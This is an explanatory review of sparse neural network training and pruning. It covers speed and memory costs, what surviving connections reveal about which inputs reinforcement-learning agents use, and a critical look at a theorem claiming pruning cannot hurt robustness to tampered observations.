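Each training step requires three matrix multiplications per layer, all of similar size when the layer is dense. The first computes the layer's output, the second passes the error back to the previous layer, and the third computes the gradient of the weights. The first two use the sparse weight matrix, but the third multiplies the layer's inputs by its errors, both of which are dense. If the program computes this gradient at every position, 90% sparsity reduces the arithmetic from 3 dense multiplications to the equivalent of 0.1 + 0.1 + 1 = 1.2, so training can become at most 2.5 times faster. RigL avoids most of this extra arithmetic because it rarely computes the full gradient.

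Many sparse-training programs also save no memory, because they multiply a full-sized weight matrix by a mask and still store gradients and running averages for every weight, including the pruned ones. Adam, the usual training algorithm for language models, keeps two such averages for each weight, one of its gradient and one of the squared gradient.

Gao and colleagues trained sparse language models for interpretability. They estimate that these models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of comparable capability. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so a program that multiplies full matrices does roughly 1,000 multiplications for each one that uses a nonzero weight. Training also left many neurons dead. Gao and colleagues tried keeping Adam's averages for only the most important weights, but this made the models noticeably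 worse.

They think better software and training methods could reduce the cost considerably. The estimate also comes from much higher sparsity than most agents use, and from programs written for quick experiments, so it is a poor guide for an agent that keeps 10 or 20% of its weights.

### Giving every neuron the same number of inputs

A regular sparsity pattern can recover some of the lost speed. *Dynamic Sparse Training with Structured Sparsity* (Lasby, Golubeva and colleagues, 2023) introduces SRigL, a version of RigL in which every active neuron in a layer has the same number of incoming weights, a pattern called constant fan-in.

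Suppose a neuron has six possible inputs and its weights are 0, 0.5, 0, 0, −0.3 and 0. The program stores the values (0.5, −0.3) and the positions (2, 5), and computes 0.5 times the second input minus 0.3 times the fifth. If every neuron has two nonzero weights, the values form a two-column table with no gaps, and so do the positions. The processor can then divide the neurons evenly among its circuits, because each neuron takes the same amount of work.

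The first version of SRigL lost accuracy at high sparsity. Lasby and colleagues found that ordinary RigL had removed some neurons entirely, including 10.9% of those in an image classifier at 95% sparsity. SRigL's constant fan-in prevented this and left many neurons with only one or two weights each.

SRigL therefore removes weak neurons deliberately. At each mask update, it counts how many of a neuron's connections are among the layer's largest weights or, for inactive connections, largest gradients. If the count is below a set share of the fan-in, SRigL removes the neuron and redistributes its weights among the other neurons. For example, with a fan-in of 10 and a threshold of 30%, SRigL would remove a neuron with only two such connections.

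This change mattered most in ViT-B/16, an image classifier that uses the transformer design common in language models. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet at 90% sparsity.

| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| RigL | 72.8% | 76.4% |
| SRigL without neuron removal | 72.6% | 71.3% |
| SRigL | 72.7% | 76.0% |
| Dense | 76.7% | 78.4% |

The ViT-B/16 reported as 90% sparse keeps about a third of its weights, because Lasby and colleagues left part of its attention layers dense and did not count that part when calculating sparsity.

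They then timed a layer from the trained ViT-B/16, with the same 3,072 inputs and 768 neurons as in the example above. At 90% sparsity, it ran 3.4 times faster than the dense layer on an Intel processor with a batch size of 1. On a Titan V, a GPU from 2017, it ran 1.7 times faster with a batch size of 256. They also timed the layer in a standard sparse format that allows any pattern of zeros. The table gives running times relative to the dense layer.

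| Test | Dense | Standard sparse format | SRigL format |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPU, one input | 1 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| GPU, 256 inputs | 1 | 7.6 | 0.59 |

On the GPU, the standard sparse format made the layer more than seven times slower than the dense version, although it did about a tenth of the multiplications. Constant fan-in accounts for most of the difference between the two sparse formats, but SRigL's format also leaves out the removed neurons. In larger batches at moderate sparsity, dropping those neurons and treating the rest of the layer as dense was often even faster.

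These timings cover only the computation of one layer's output. Lasby and colleagues did not show that training with SRigL takes less time than dense training.

### Whole language models on newer hardware

The gains are smaller when measured over a whole network. In *Memory-Efficient LLM Training with Dynamic Sparsity*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) timed a language model with a billion parameters whose active weights came in blocks of 64. It ran about 1.3 times faster than the dense model when its sparse layers were at 70% sparsity, and 1.6 times faster at 95%. The speedup is limited partly because some layers stay dense, and Xiao and colleagues also blame current software and hardware.

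Pruning saves more time when memory is the main bottleneck. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the processor reads all the weights again for each token. With few requests running at once, the processor spends most of its time waiting for weights to arrive, so a smaller network saves time even if its arithmetic is inefficient. *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (Randrianantenaina, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) cites a measurement on LLaMA-2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. At 90% sparsity, with software written for scattered zeros, the model responded 2.5 times faster on an RTX 3090 graphics card and used 4.6 times less memory.

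But the pruned model was much worse. Perplexity measures how uncertain a language model is about the next token, and lower is better. The dense model's perplexity was 5.5 on a standard collection of Wikipedia text. Pruning to 90% sparsity raised it to 21, even with the best method that Randrianantenaina and colleagues tested. These methods also prune models that have already been trained, so they save nothing on the original training.

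### Slower learning with batch normalization

In *SparseOpt*, Adnan, Jain and colleagues (2026) note that dynamic sparse training can take up to five times as many passes through the data as dense training to reach the same accuracy. Even if each step ran 1.7 times faster, five times as many steps would take 2.9 times as long as dense training. They conclude that existing methods save little or no total training time, even on hardware that speeds up sparse networks.

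They trace part of the problem to batch normalization, which many image classifiers use to stabilize training. It divides each neuron's summed input by the standard deviation of that sum over a batch of examples. A neuron with fewer connections adds up fewer terms, so its sum usually varies less. If a share s of its connections is missing, the standard deviation shrinks by a factor of √(1 − s). The gradient passes back through the same division and therefore grows:

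sparse gradient = dense gradient / √(1 − s)

This derivation assumes that weights and inputs are independent and average zero, but it closely matched measured gradients in a small network.

If two neurons have equal gradients in a dense layer, and pruning removes half of one neuron's connections and 90% of the other's, their gradients grow by factors of 1.4 and 3.2 respectively. The sparser neuron then gets a larger share of the training step. These factors change abruptly when a mask update changes the number of connections.

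SparseOpt multiplies each neuron's gradient by √(1 − s) to cancel the distortion, then rescales the layer's gradients to keep their overall size about the same. Adnan and colleagues tuned the ordinary and corrected versions separately. The table shows RigL's accuracy with ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

| Sparsity | Passes through the data | Ordinary training | SparseOpt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90 | 73.9% | 74.4% |
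| 90% | 270 | 75.3% | 75.3% |
| 97% | 90 | 69.9% | 71.2% |
| 97% | 270 | 72.4% | 72.7% |

The correction helps most in short runs at high sparsity. On CIFAR-100, at 97% sparsity, RigL with SparseOpt reached 57.0% accuracy after 200 passes, slightly more than ordinary RigL reached after 300. The saving is useful, but most of the extra training is still necessary.

Adnan and colleagues' preliminary analysis suggests that layer normalization, which the SimBa agents use, can also harm sparse training. Yet large sparse SimBa agents outperformed dense ones, so any harm to them was smaller than the benefit of sparsity.

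### Newly grown weights can disrupt training

Xiao and colleagues found another drawback of rewiring when they trained language models with 60 million to a billion parameters. Each time SET or RigL grew new connections, the loss jumped and then slowly recovered. The jumps were higher in larger models.

They blame Adam's running averages. Adam changes a weight by

step = α · |m| / √v

where α is the learning rate, m is the running average of the gradient g, and v is the running average of g². A weight with a long history usually moves by less than α, because positive and negative gradients partly cancel out in m. A new weight has no history. After its first gradient, m is 0.1 · g and v is 0.001 · g² with Adam's usual settings, so

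step = α · 0.1 / √0.001 ≈ 3.16 · α

Adam normally corrects for a short history, but it bases the correction on the total number of training steps, so the correction has faded by the time a new weight is added late in training.

Two experiments support this explanation. Removing connections without growing new ones caused no jumps, and giving new weights Adam averages that had been kept up to date nearly eliminated the jumps. Xiao and colleagues' method, SMET, counts steps separately for each new weight so that Adam's correction works again. It also raises each new weight's learning rate gradually from zero over ten steps, and multiplies the whole sparse network's learning rate by 1/√density, which is 3.16 at 90% sparsity.

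The table shows perplexity for a model with 350 million parameters.

| Method | 50% sparse | 70% sparse | 80% sparse | 90% sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed mask | 22.9 | 23.6 | 25.4 | 27.4 |
| RigL | 25.8 | 27.8 | 28.9 | 29.9 |
| SET | 24.7 | 26.4 | 27.9 | 29.0 |
| SET with gentler starts only | 22.5 | 24.1 | 25.6 | 27.7 |
| SMET | 21.6 | 22.9 | 23.9 | 25.9 |

Ordinary rewiring did worse than no rewiring at every sparsity level. Gentler starts closed most of the gap, but even then SET beat the fixed mask only at 50% sparsity. SMET's clear lead also depended on the higher learning rate. The learning rate was changed only for the rewired networks, so a fixed mask might have improved with a higher rate too.

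SMET keeps gradients and Adam averages only for active weights, which saves memory during training. Xiao and colleagues report no reduction in training time.

Agents often train with Adam too, so the same oversized steps could explain why rewiring disrupts some of them. The SMET experiments used only language models, but the remedy would be easy to try in an agent.

### Loss depends on average size during training

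Jin, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *The Journey Matters*, found that the average size of a gradually pruned language model over all training steps predicts its final loss. They adapted a widely used formula for dense models:

L = A / N̄^a + B / D^b + E

Here N̄ is the average number of active weights, D is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. For a dense model, N̄ is the number of weights.

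The best general schedule spent 25% of the training arithmetic on the dense network, 50% on gradual pruning and 25% on the final sparse network. Steps get cheaper as the network shrinks, so the last phase contains far more steps than the first. For a final sparsity of 80%, this works out as follows:

| Phase | Share of arithmetic | Average share of weights active | Share of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
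| Dense | 25% | 100% | 10% |
| Pruning | 50% | 50% | 40% |
| Final sparse network | 25% | 20% | 50% |

On average, 40% of the weights remain during training (0.1 × 100% + 0.4 × 50% + 0.5 × 20%). A model that starts with 138 million prunable weights therefore averages about 55 million and ends with 28 million. It should reach the same loss as a dense model with 55 million weights trained on the same text. Gradual pruning makes the finished model half as large as that dense model, but training takes the same amount of arithmetic.

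Jin, Humayun and colleagues fitted the formula to 30 training runs, with models of 58 to 468 million parameters and final sparsities of up to 80%. Its predictions were off by 0.016 on average, with the largest errors at 60% sparsity.

These counts overstate the savings. The program masked the pruned weights but still multiplied by them. At 80% sparsity, the actual computation could therefore be up to five times the amount counted, and for the schedule above it would be about 2.5 times. The smaller final model may not save storage either. With 2 bytes for each value and 2 for each position, its 28 million weights take up 110 MB, the same as the dense model's 55 million. Storing the positions as a bitmap would reduce this to 72 MB.

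The formula may not apply to other kinds of sparse training. For a network whose number of active weights never changes, it would predict the same result as for a small dense network with that many weights, but RigL's sparse networks clearly beat dense networks of that size on ImageNet. The formula would also need changing for agents, which often get worse when their dense networks grow.

### What matters for an agent

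Training an agent also means running its environment, often a simulator. If each step takes 6 milliseconds of simulation and 4 milliseconds of network computation, making the network 1.7 times faster reduces the total from 10 to 8.4 milliseconds, a saving of 16%. If the sparse agent then needs 20% more steps, the saving disappears. If it needs 40% fewer steps, training takes 40% less time even when the network runs no faster.

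When simulation takes a lot of computation, learning in fewer steps helps more than reducing the network's arithmetic. Sokar and colleagues reported 40–50% fewer training steps on HalfCheetah, which could matter more than their reduction in weights if it holds up on other tasks. On a physical robot, each extra step also takes real time and wears out parts.

After training, an actor-critic agent needs only its actor, so a sparse critic can reduce the computation needed for training but not for running the finished agent. The actor usually handles one observation at a time, which resembles the CPU test where SRigL's layer ran 3.4 times faster. However, that layer had 33 times as many weights as the whole control network in the earlier example. In such a small network, fixed overheads probably take up a larger share of the running time, so the speed-up could be much smaller.

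Saving storage may be a better reason to make a small actor sparse. The example network has 71,424 weights and takes up 286 KB. At 90% sparsity, it needs about 43 KB, including a 2-byte position for each remaining weight, so it might fit on a cheap microcontroller that couldn't hold the dense version.

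## Inspection of trained networks: where the connections end up

A network limited to a fixed number of connections can keep one only by giving up another. The connections left after training therefore give some idea of which inputs, neurons and layers the network relies on. Researchers who hope that pruning makes agents easier to understand mostly use this kind of evidence.

### Hubs and empty borders

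SET starts with a random mask, in which most neurons in a layer have a similar number of connections. Mocanu and colleagues found that training often changes this pattern. A few hidden neurons become hubs with many connections, while most keep only a few. They compare the result to a scale-free network, in which the share of neurons with d connections is roughly

P(d) ∝ d^(−γ)

with γ usually between 2 and 3. If γ is 2.5, neurons with 100 connections are about 316 times rarer than neurons with 10. In a random mask with an average of 10 connections per neuron, a neuron with 100 would almost never occur.

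SET adds new connections at random, so hubs probably form because some neurons lose fewer of their old ones. If a neuron detects something useful, its weights tend to grow and survive the next removal.

Mocanu and colleagues looked for hubs in restricted Boltzmann machines, which learn to model data without labels. The scale-free pattern appeared in 70 of 99 combinations of dataset, network size and training setting. On a genetics dataset, it appeared only in the larger networks. Their statistical test checked only whether the connection counts were related to a scale-free distribution, so another uneven distribution might fit just as well.

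The inputs are easier to interpret than the hidden neurons. When the networks learned from small images of handwritten digits, connections became concentrated on the central pixels, where the digits appear, and pixels near the edges ended up with few or none. On a set of object silhouettes, whose shapes vary more, even the least connected pixels kept a considerable number of connections.

Averaging the digit images would also show that their edges are nearly always blank. The method would be more useful for an agent, because which inputs matter depends on the agent's task and may not be visible in the data.

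### Critics need more weights than actors

Graesser and colleagues studied how best to divide a limited number of weights between an agent's parts. SAC has one actor and two critics of similar size, so the actor normally has 34% of the weights and the critics together have 66%. The researchers varied this split in both dense and RigL agents while holding the total at 100%, 20% or 10% of the standard dense agent's weights.

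Giving the critics only 10–20% of the weights greatly reduced the return at every budget, most of all at the two smaller ones. Giving the actor only 10% rarely made a difference, and it was the best split for small dense agents on Humanoid. Sparse agents seemed more sensitive to the split, especially at high sparsity.

The two critics split the critic share equally, so a 20% share gives each critic 10%, the same as an actor with a 10% share. Performance fell with critics of that size but usually not with an actor of that size, so having two critics doesn't fully explain the difference.

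Graesser and colleagues conclude that estimating values is harder than choosing actions. The actor only needs to pick a good action. If braking is worth 10 and accelerating is worth 2, the actor has to brake, while the critic has to estimate both values roughly correctly and revise them as the agent's behaviour changes. But the actor learns from the critic's estimates, so a critic that is too small also harms the actor. The experiment doesn't separate this effect from the difficulty of the critic's own task.

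Weights must also be divided among the layers of a single network. The Erdős–Rényi rule, which suits agents better than a uniform density, gives the small input and output layers a higher density. In the earlier control network, it raises the number of connections per sensor from about 26 to about 115. This makes sense because hidden neurons can partly replace one another, whereas the angle of a robot's left knee might reach the network through only one sensor.

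### Finding the useful sensors

A dense input layer is less attractive when most of the inputs are useless. In *Automatic Noise Filtering with Dynamic Sparse Training in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Grooten, Sokar and colleagues (2023) gave MuJoCo agents extra inputs containing only random numbers, which changed at every step, and did not tell the agents which inputs were real. With d real sensors and a share n of all inputs being noise, an agent has d / (1 − n) inputs in total. HalfCheetah's 17 sensors become 170 inputs at 90% noise and 1,700 at 99%, while Humanoid's 376 become 3,760 and 37,600.

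Grooten and colleagues' method, Automatic Noise Filtering (ANF), applies SET to the input layers of the actor and critics. Each input layer keeps 20% of its possible connections, and ANF replaces 5% of these every 1,000 steps. They tested noise levels from 80% to 99% on four robots, with five seeds and a million training steps. The table shows TD3's returns at 90% noise, with the number of weights in the actor in brackets. In the last column, the middle layer is sparse too.

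| Task | Dense | ANF | ANF, 95% sparse overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 817 (1,032,448) | 4,968 (262,400) | 4,806 (51,622) |
| HalfCheetah | 9,453 (110,592) | 11,086 (75,776) | 8,358 (5,529) |
| Walker2d | 3,555 (110,592) | 4,622 (75,776) | 2,677 (5,529) |
| Hopper | 2,942 (94,464) | 3,330 (71,936) | 2,807 (4,723) |

On Humanoid, ANF did about as well as dense agents do without noise, though it also struggled at higher noise levels. On the other three robots, the gap between ANF and the dense agents grew as the noise increased. With SAC on HalfCheetah at 98% noise, ANF reached 9,250 and the dense agent 6,124.

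Some of the benefit comes from having fewer connections to noise. On Humanoid at 90% noise, a fixed random mask in the input layer beat the dense agent, but ANF did significantly better than the mask.

At the start of training, each input has connections to about 51 of the 256 neurons in the first hidden layer. In the HalfCheetah agents that Grooten and colleagues inspected, the average number of connections per input then rose for real sensors and fell for noise inputs. Some of the 17 real sensors ended up with fewer than 51 connections, which suggests that the agent hardly needed them.

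The noise inputs cannot lose all their connections, because ANF keeps the total constant. With 170 inputs, the layer has 170 × 256 × 0.2 = 8,704 connections. The 17 real sensors can use at most 17 × 256 = 4,352 of them, so the 153 noise inputs must keep at least 28 each on average. A connection can therefore survive on an input that contains no information.

New connections land at random, so at 90% noise most of them attach to noise inputs. The sorting happens when the program removes the smallest weights. Grooten and colleagues use a simple case to explain why weights on noise stay small. Suppose the correct output is a · x₁, and a network computes w₁ · x₁ + w₂ · x₂, where x₂ is noise. Once w₁ is close to a, the gradient of the squared error for w₂ is approximately

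w₂ · x₂²

The gradient with respect to w₂ has the same sign as w₂, so every training step moves w₂ towards zero. If w₂ is 0.5, x₂ is 2 and the step size is 0.1, the next value is 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.5 × 4 = 0.3.

Until w₁ is close to a, the gradient has another term, (w₁ − a) · x₁ · x₂. This term averages to zero if the noise is centred on zero, but it may not if the noise has a nonzero mean. This may partly explain why such noise was much harder to filter. The table shows SAC's returns on HalfCheetah at 98% noise.

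| Average value of the noise | Dense | ANF |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6,124 | 9,250 |
| 1 | 3,744 | 5,642 |
| −2 | 419 | 5,048 |
| 4 | −35 | 637 |

Grooten and colleagues also drew noise from the distributions of the real sensors' values, so that the fake inputs looked more like real ones. ANF and dense TD3 agents both did worse, but ANF stayed well ahead.

The best evidence that the connections track relevance comes from an experiment in which the experimenters shuffled all the inputs after every million steps without telling the agent. Because 95% of the inputs were noise, most real sensor readings then arrived at inputs that had previously carried noise. The average number of connections to real sensors fell almost to its starting value after each shuffle, then quickly recovered. ANF also regained its performance faster than the dense agents. The connections followed the information to its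 new inputs, so the pattern cannot be left over from the initial mask.

### Maps of what a task needs

*On Lottery Tickets and Minimal Task Representations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Vischer, Lange and Sprekeler, 2021) obtained even clearer maps by applying Frankle and Carbin's search for winning tickets to agents. Each round removed the smallest 20% of the weights across all layers. This method prunes between training runs instead of during one, so the maps show what magnitude pruning can reveal about an agent, but not what dynamic pruning does.

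One agent had to collect coins on a grid of 10 by 20 squares while avoiding poison and two patrolling enemies. Its 1,200 inputs formed six maps of the grid, each marking the positions of one kind of object. Pruning removed every connection from many inputs, including those on the enemy maps for squares the enemies could never enter. Vischer and colleagues then trained a new dense network on only the remaining inputs, and it learned as fast as one with all 1,200.

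The maps also made sense in simplified Atari games. In Space Invaders, the agent kept information about enemy bullets only at positions one step away from hitting it. In Breakout, pruning removed the bottom row of the ball's map, since the game is over once the ball reaches that row.

In control tasks, the inputs that survived pruning were physical quantities. An agent that balances a pole on a cart kept the pole's angle and angular velocity but lost the cart's position and velocity. An agent that swings up a two-part pendulum kept only the two angular velocities. A walking robot could reach full performance with 11 of its 22 inputs, and a four-legged one with 22 of 28.

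To test how much of this information lies in the masks, Vischer and colleagues shuffled the starting weights within each layer but kept the masks. This did little harm to most fully connected agents. Shuffling the masks as well made it much harder to prune the agents without losing performance. The starting weights mattered more for convolutional agents.

Networks trained to copy an expert tolerated more pruning before their returns fell than networks that learned from reward. An agent therefore seems to need more weights to discover a good behaviour than to carry it out, perhaps because it has to explore and cope with changing data.

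### Ranking inputs by their connections

If surviving connections point to useful inputs, a sparse network could also help select the most informative variables in a dataset. Atashgahi, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Unveiling the Power of Sparse Neural Networks for Feature Selection*. They used 18 datasets, including images, texts and gene measurements, but none involved agents. They trained a network, ranked its inputs and kept the top 100. Then they trained a separate classifier on those inputs alone and measured its accuracy.

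The simplest way to rank inputs is by strength, the sum of the absolute weights on an input's connections. In the SET example with three inputs and four hidden neurons, the strengths before the first update are 0.90, 0.80 and 0.95, so input 3 ranks first. This ranking does not account for anything after the first layer.

Attribution instead measures how much the output changes when an input changes slightly. Suppose the example network has one output, all four hidden neurons are active, and their outgoing weights are 1, 1, 1 and 0.1. The effect of each input is then the sum over its paths:

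- Input 1: 0.80 × 1 − 0.10 × 1 = 0.70
- Input 2: −0.50 × 1 + 0.30 × 0.1 = −0.47
- Input 3: 0.05 × 1 − 0.90 × 0.1 = −0.04

Input 3 now ranks last because its largest weight leads to a neuron that barely affects the output. Atashgahi and colleagues average the size of this effect over all examples and sum the results over all outputs.

Inputs selected by applying attribution to SET networks led to higher accuracy than those selected by applying it to dense networks on 11 of the 18 datasets, though many differences were tiny. The table shows four cases where the choice of method mattered more.

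| Dataset | Dense, attribution | SET, attribution | RigL, attribution | SET, strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCMAC (text) | 85.0% | 87.9% | 81.7% | 86.8% |
| Yale (faces) | 63.9% | 65.8% | 73.9% | 74.5% |
| Carcinom (genes) | 84.6% | 83.4% | 80.0% | 89.1% |
| Madelon (artificial, noisy) | 81.5% | 76.6% | 75.8% | 78.4% |

On Madelon, the dense network selected better inputs than any of the sparse ones, so sparsity does not always help separate signal from noise. SET and RigL both remove the smallest weights but led to clearly different results on some datasets, so the connections that survive depend partly on the rule for growing new ones.

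Atashgahi and colleagues got better results when they added up an input's importance over the whole of training than when they used only the final network. Connections change during training, so a single mask may include recently added ones that the next update would remove.

### Does survival show importance?

These results suggest that inputs with many surviving connections tend to matter more than inputs with few. But it is risky to conclude that a particular connection is important just because it survived.

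Different runs produce different masks because SET chooses new connections at random. Two random masks that each keep 20% of a layer's connections would share only a fifth of the connections they keep. Hidden neurons can also swap places without changing what the network does, so two masks might look unrelated even if the networks work alike. Inputs keep the same meaning in every run, so it is better to compare the number of connections each input has than to compare individual connections.

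A weight's magnitude also depends on its starting size. Starting weights are often set in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of inputs to the layer, so they are eight times as large in a layer with 4 inputs as in one with 256. Vischer and colleagues found that this protected small input layers from pruning, because their method compares weights across all layers. When they made the input layer's starting weights ten times smaller, they could identify the essential inputs within a few rounds. With an even larger reduction, pruning removed too much of the input layer. The map therefore depends on the size of the starting weights as well as on the task. This affects ANF less, because it prunes only the input layer and starts new weights at zero.

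The units of the inputs also affect which connections magnitude pruning removes. A weight of 0.5 on a distance in metres has the same effect as a weight of 0.005 on that distance in centimetres, but magnitude pruning would remove the second much sooner. Rescaling all inputs to a similar range before training reduces this problem.

Vischer and colleagues trained a new agent on the surviving inputs, which is a better test than looking at the weights. The result shows that these inputs are sufficient for the task, but not that each one is necessary or that the pruned inputs are useless. If two sensors measure nearly the same thing, pruning might keep either one. To check whether an input is necessary, researchers would have to remove it, train again and see whether the return falls.

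### Which inputs, but not how

A map of the inputs provides only limited interpretability. An agent that collects coins and one that avoids them both need the coins' positions, so their input maps could look identical. The agents differ in how their hidden layers use this information.

Input maps can still help to check an agent. An input with no connections left cannot affect the agent's actions in any situation, including ones that never came up in testing. But the same information might reach the agent through a related input. For example, a robot with no connection to its speed sensor might infer its speed from its joints. A map could also show that an agent relies on something it should ignore.

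The agent studies described so far inspect individual connections only at the input layer, or count weights per layer or network. None traces a decision through the hidden layers of a dynamically pruned agent. Vischer and colleagues say it is hard to assess whether masks in later layers have a similar meaning, and suggest that removing whole hidden neurons might make those layers easier to interpret.

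Another approach is to design a small sparse network from the start. *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy* (Lechner, Hasani and colleagues, 2020) describes a steering controller with 19 neurons and 253 connections, loosely inspired by a worm's nervous system. Its designers chose the sparse wiring pattern, and training set the connection strengths. By comparison, the smallest HalfCheetah actor in the noise experiments has 512 hidden neurons and 5,529 weights.

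In AIhub's *New sparse RNN architecture applied to autonomous vehicle control* (2020), Hasani says that the role of every cell in any driving decision can be identified. With 19 neurons, a person can at least plot the activity of each one while the car drives, as Lechner and colleagues did. But a neuron that is active in left turns doesn't necessarily cause them. To find out whether it does, one would have to change its activity and see whether the car steers differently.

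The 19-neuron controller is also only part of the system. A separate convolutional network first reduces the camera image to 32 features, so even a complete account of the controller would not explain how the system recognizes the road. The controller may be easier to understand because it is small and has a planned layout, but a dynamically pruned agent usually has neither advantage.

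## A proof about pruned agents under attack, and its test

Pruning can reveal which sensors an agent relies on, but not how badly the agent would behave if someone falsified those sensors' readings. In *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*, Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues (2025) derive a limit on how much reward an agent can lose to such tampering, and prove that pruning never raises this limit. They also attacked pruned agents to test whether pruning makes agents more robust in practice.

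### Tampering with observations

In this setting, an adversary changes what the agent observes but not the world. Suppose a robot leans forward by 5 degrees and the adversary makes its sensor report 3 degrees. The robot chooses an action that suits a lean of 3 degrees, and the simulator applies it to a robot leaning by 5. The adversary can do this at every step, but it can't move an observation by more than a distance ε, called the attack budget.

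Certified robustness is a guarantee that holds against every attack within the budget. Testing an agent with particular attacks gives weaker evidence, because an untested attack might do more damage.

### The theorem

Let V(s) be the future reward the agent can expect from state s without an attack, and V_attack(s) the reward it can expect under the worst possible attack. Pedley and colleagues prove that for every state

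V(s) − V_attack(s) ≤ α · c · L · ε

Here α depends on the size of the rewards and on how much later rewards count, c depends on how randomly the agent acts, and L is a product with one factor for each layer's weight matrix W:

L = product over all layers of min(‖W‖_F, √(‖W‖₁ · ‖W‖_∞))

The Frobenius norm ‖W‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. To find ‖W‖₁, add up the absolute values in each column and take the largest sum. ‖W‖_∞ is the same for rows. (The formula also has a factor for the neurons' activation functions, which is 1 for common choices.)

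The proof has four steps:

1. The reward lost to an attack is at most α times the largest change the attack can cause in the agent's action probabilities. If an agent brakes with probability 0.7 given the true observation and 0.5 given the false one, the change is 0.2.
2. That change is at most c times the shift in the network's output.
3. The shift is at most L · ε, because no layer can stretch a difference between two inputs by more than its factor in L.
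4. Replacing a weight with zero cannot increase any of the three norms, so it cannot increase L.

For example, suppose a network has two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output. Its first matrix has the rows (2, 1) and (0, 2), and its second is the single row (3, 4). The first matrix has a Frobenius norm of √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3, and its largest row and column sums are both 3, so its factor is 3. The second matrix has a factor of √(9 + 16) = 5, so L = 3 × 5 = 15. If the input moves by 0.1, the output can move by at most 1.5.

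Pruning the weight of 1 leaves the first matrix with the rows (2, 0) and (0, 2). Its Frobenius norm is now 2.83, and its largest row and column sums are both 2. Its factor drops to 2 and L drops to 10. The network's actual sensitivity also falls in this case, from 12.5 to 10 when both hidden neurons are active.

### The guarantee can improve while the agent gets worse

The theorem concerns the guarantee, not the agent's actual sensitivity, which can change in the opposite direction. For example, a network might have one input x and two hidden neurons, with incoming weights (1, 1) and outgoing weights (1, −1). Both neurons compute the same value and the output subtracts one from the other, so the output is always zero, even when the input is a false reading.

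If pruning deletes the −1, the paths no longer cancel. For positive x, the output now equals x, even when x is a false reading. But L has fallen from √2 · √2 = 2 to √2 · 1 ≈ 1.41.

| | Before pruning | After pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Actual sensitivity | 0 | 1 |
| L | 2 | 1.41 |

The theorem is correct in both cases, since the actual sensitivity never exceeds L. But it does not support the abstract's claim that "pruning never makes the policy less robust".

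Magnitude pruning can also cause this problem. If the outgoing weights are 1.01 and −0.99, it removes −0.99, the weight with the smallest magnitude in the network. The output then changes from 0.02x to 1.01x, which makes the agent about 50 times as sensitive.

Pedley and colleagues also derive a limit from the network's actual sensitivity near each state. They note that this limit is often much tighter, but that pruning may raise it.

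The main guarantee is too loose to be very informative about the paper's own agents. Their discount factor γ is 0.99, which makes α about 19,800 times the largest possible reward per step. They choose actions with a standard deviation of 0.1, which makes c about 4. The limit on lost reward is therefore about 79,000 · L · ε times the largest reward per step. But discounted rewards can only add up to between −100 and 100 times the largest reward per step, so no attack can reduce the total by more than 200 times that reward.

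At the smallest attack budget in the experiments, 0.05, the theorem adds information only if L is below about 0.05. Such an agent's average action would shift by at most 0.05 when its observation changed by a full unit, so it could hardly react to falling. The proof also uses the total change in an observation, whereas the experiments limit the change in each sensor separately. When all 17 of HalfCheetah's sensors can be wrong at once, the total change can be √17 (about four) times the limit for each sensor.

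Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, found an error in the earlier result that supplies α. The corrected value is 2/(1 − γ)² times the largest reward, which is only 1% higher than the earlier value when γ is 0.99. Since α is the same before and after pruning, the correction does not affect the argument that pruning cannot raise the limit.

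Training matters more, because the theorem compares a network with a pruned copy whose remaining weights are unchanged, while an agent pruned during training keeps learning. If training doubled the remaining outgoing weight in the example above, L would rise to 2.83, higher than before pruning. Pedley and colleagues acknowledge that training can increase the norms, and say that each pruning step counteracts this growth. The theorem therefore doesn't predict that a trained sparse agent will be more robust than a trained dense one.

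### Weighing lost performance against robustness

An agent with no weights would act the same way whatever it observed. False readings could not change its behaviour, so it would have a perfect guarantee, but it would be useless. Pedley and colleagues therefore derive a second limit that includes the performance lost to pruning.

It concerns regret, which is how much less an agent earns than some reference agent. Suppose the reference agent earns 1,000, the unpruned agent 900, the pruned agent 870, and the pruned agent under attack 700. The pruned agent's regret under attack is 300, made up of 100 that the unpruned agent already lacked, 30 lost to pruning and 170 lost to the attack. The theorem limits the last two parts:

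regret under attack ≤ regret of the unpruned agent + α · c · S · ‖Δθ‖ + α · c · L′ · ε

‖Δθ‖ is the size of the change pruning makes to the weights, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squares of the removed weights. S measures how strongly the output reacts to changes in the weights, averaged along a straight line from the old weights to the new ones. L′ is L after pruning.

As pruning continues, ‖Δθ‖ grows and L′ shrinks. Pedley and colleagues therefore expect a "sweet spot" at an intermediate sparsity, where pruning has made the agent more robust but hasn't yet removed much of what it needs. Magnitude pruning should do well because removing small weights keeps ‖Δθ‖ low.

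A simple calculation illustrates the trade-off. It assumes three layers whose weights follow a normal distribution centred on zero, and uses only the Frobenius norms. The table gives ‖Δθ‖ as a percentage of the norm of all the weights, and L′ as a percentage of L.

| Sparsity | ‖Δθ‖, magnitude | L′, magnitude | ‖Δθ‖, random | L′, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 12% | 98% | 55% | 59% |
| 50% | 27% | 90% | 71% | 35% |
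| 70% | 47% | 69% | 84% | 16% |
| 90% | 75% | 29% | 95% | 3% |

Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights, so it changes the network less than random pruning does, but it also improves the guarantee more slowly. Random pruning removes large weights too, which lowers L′ much faster.

The formula does not guarantee an optimum at intermediate sparsity. If S stayed constant and both terms counted equally, the sum for magnitude pruning would be highest, not lowest, between 50% and 70% sparsity. An intermediate optimum requires agents to lose little performance as pruning begins and much more as sparsity increases. Experiments show that many sparse agents behave this way, but this doesn't follow from the theorem.

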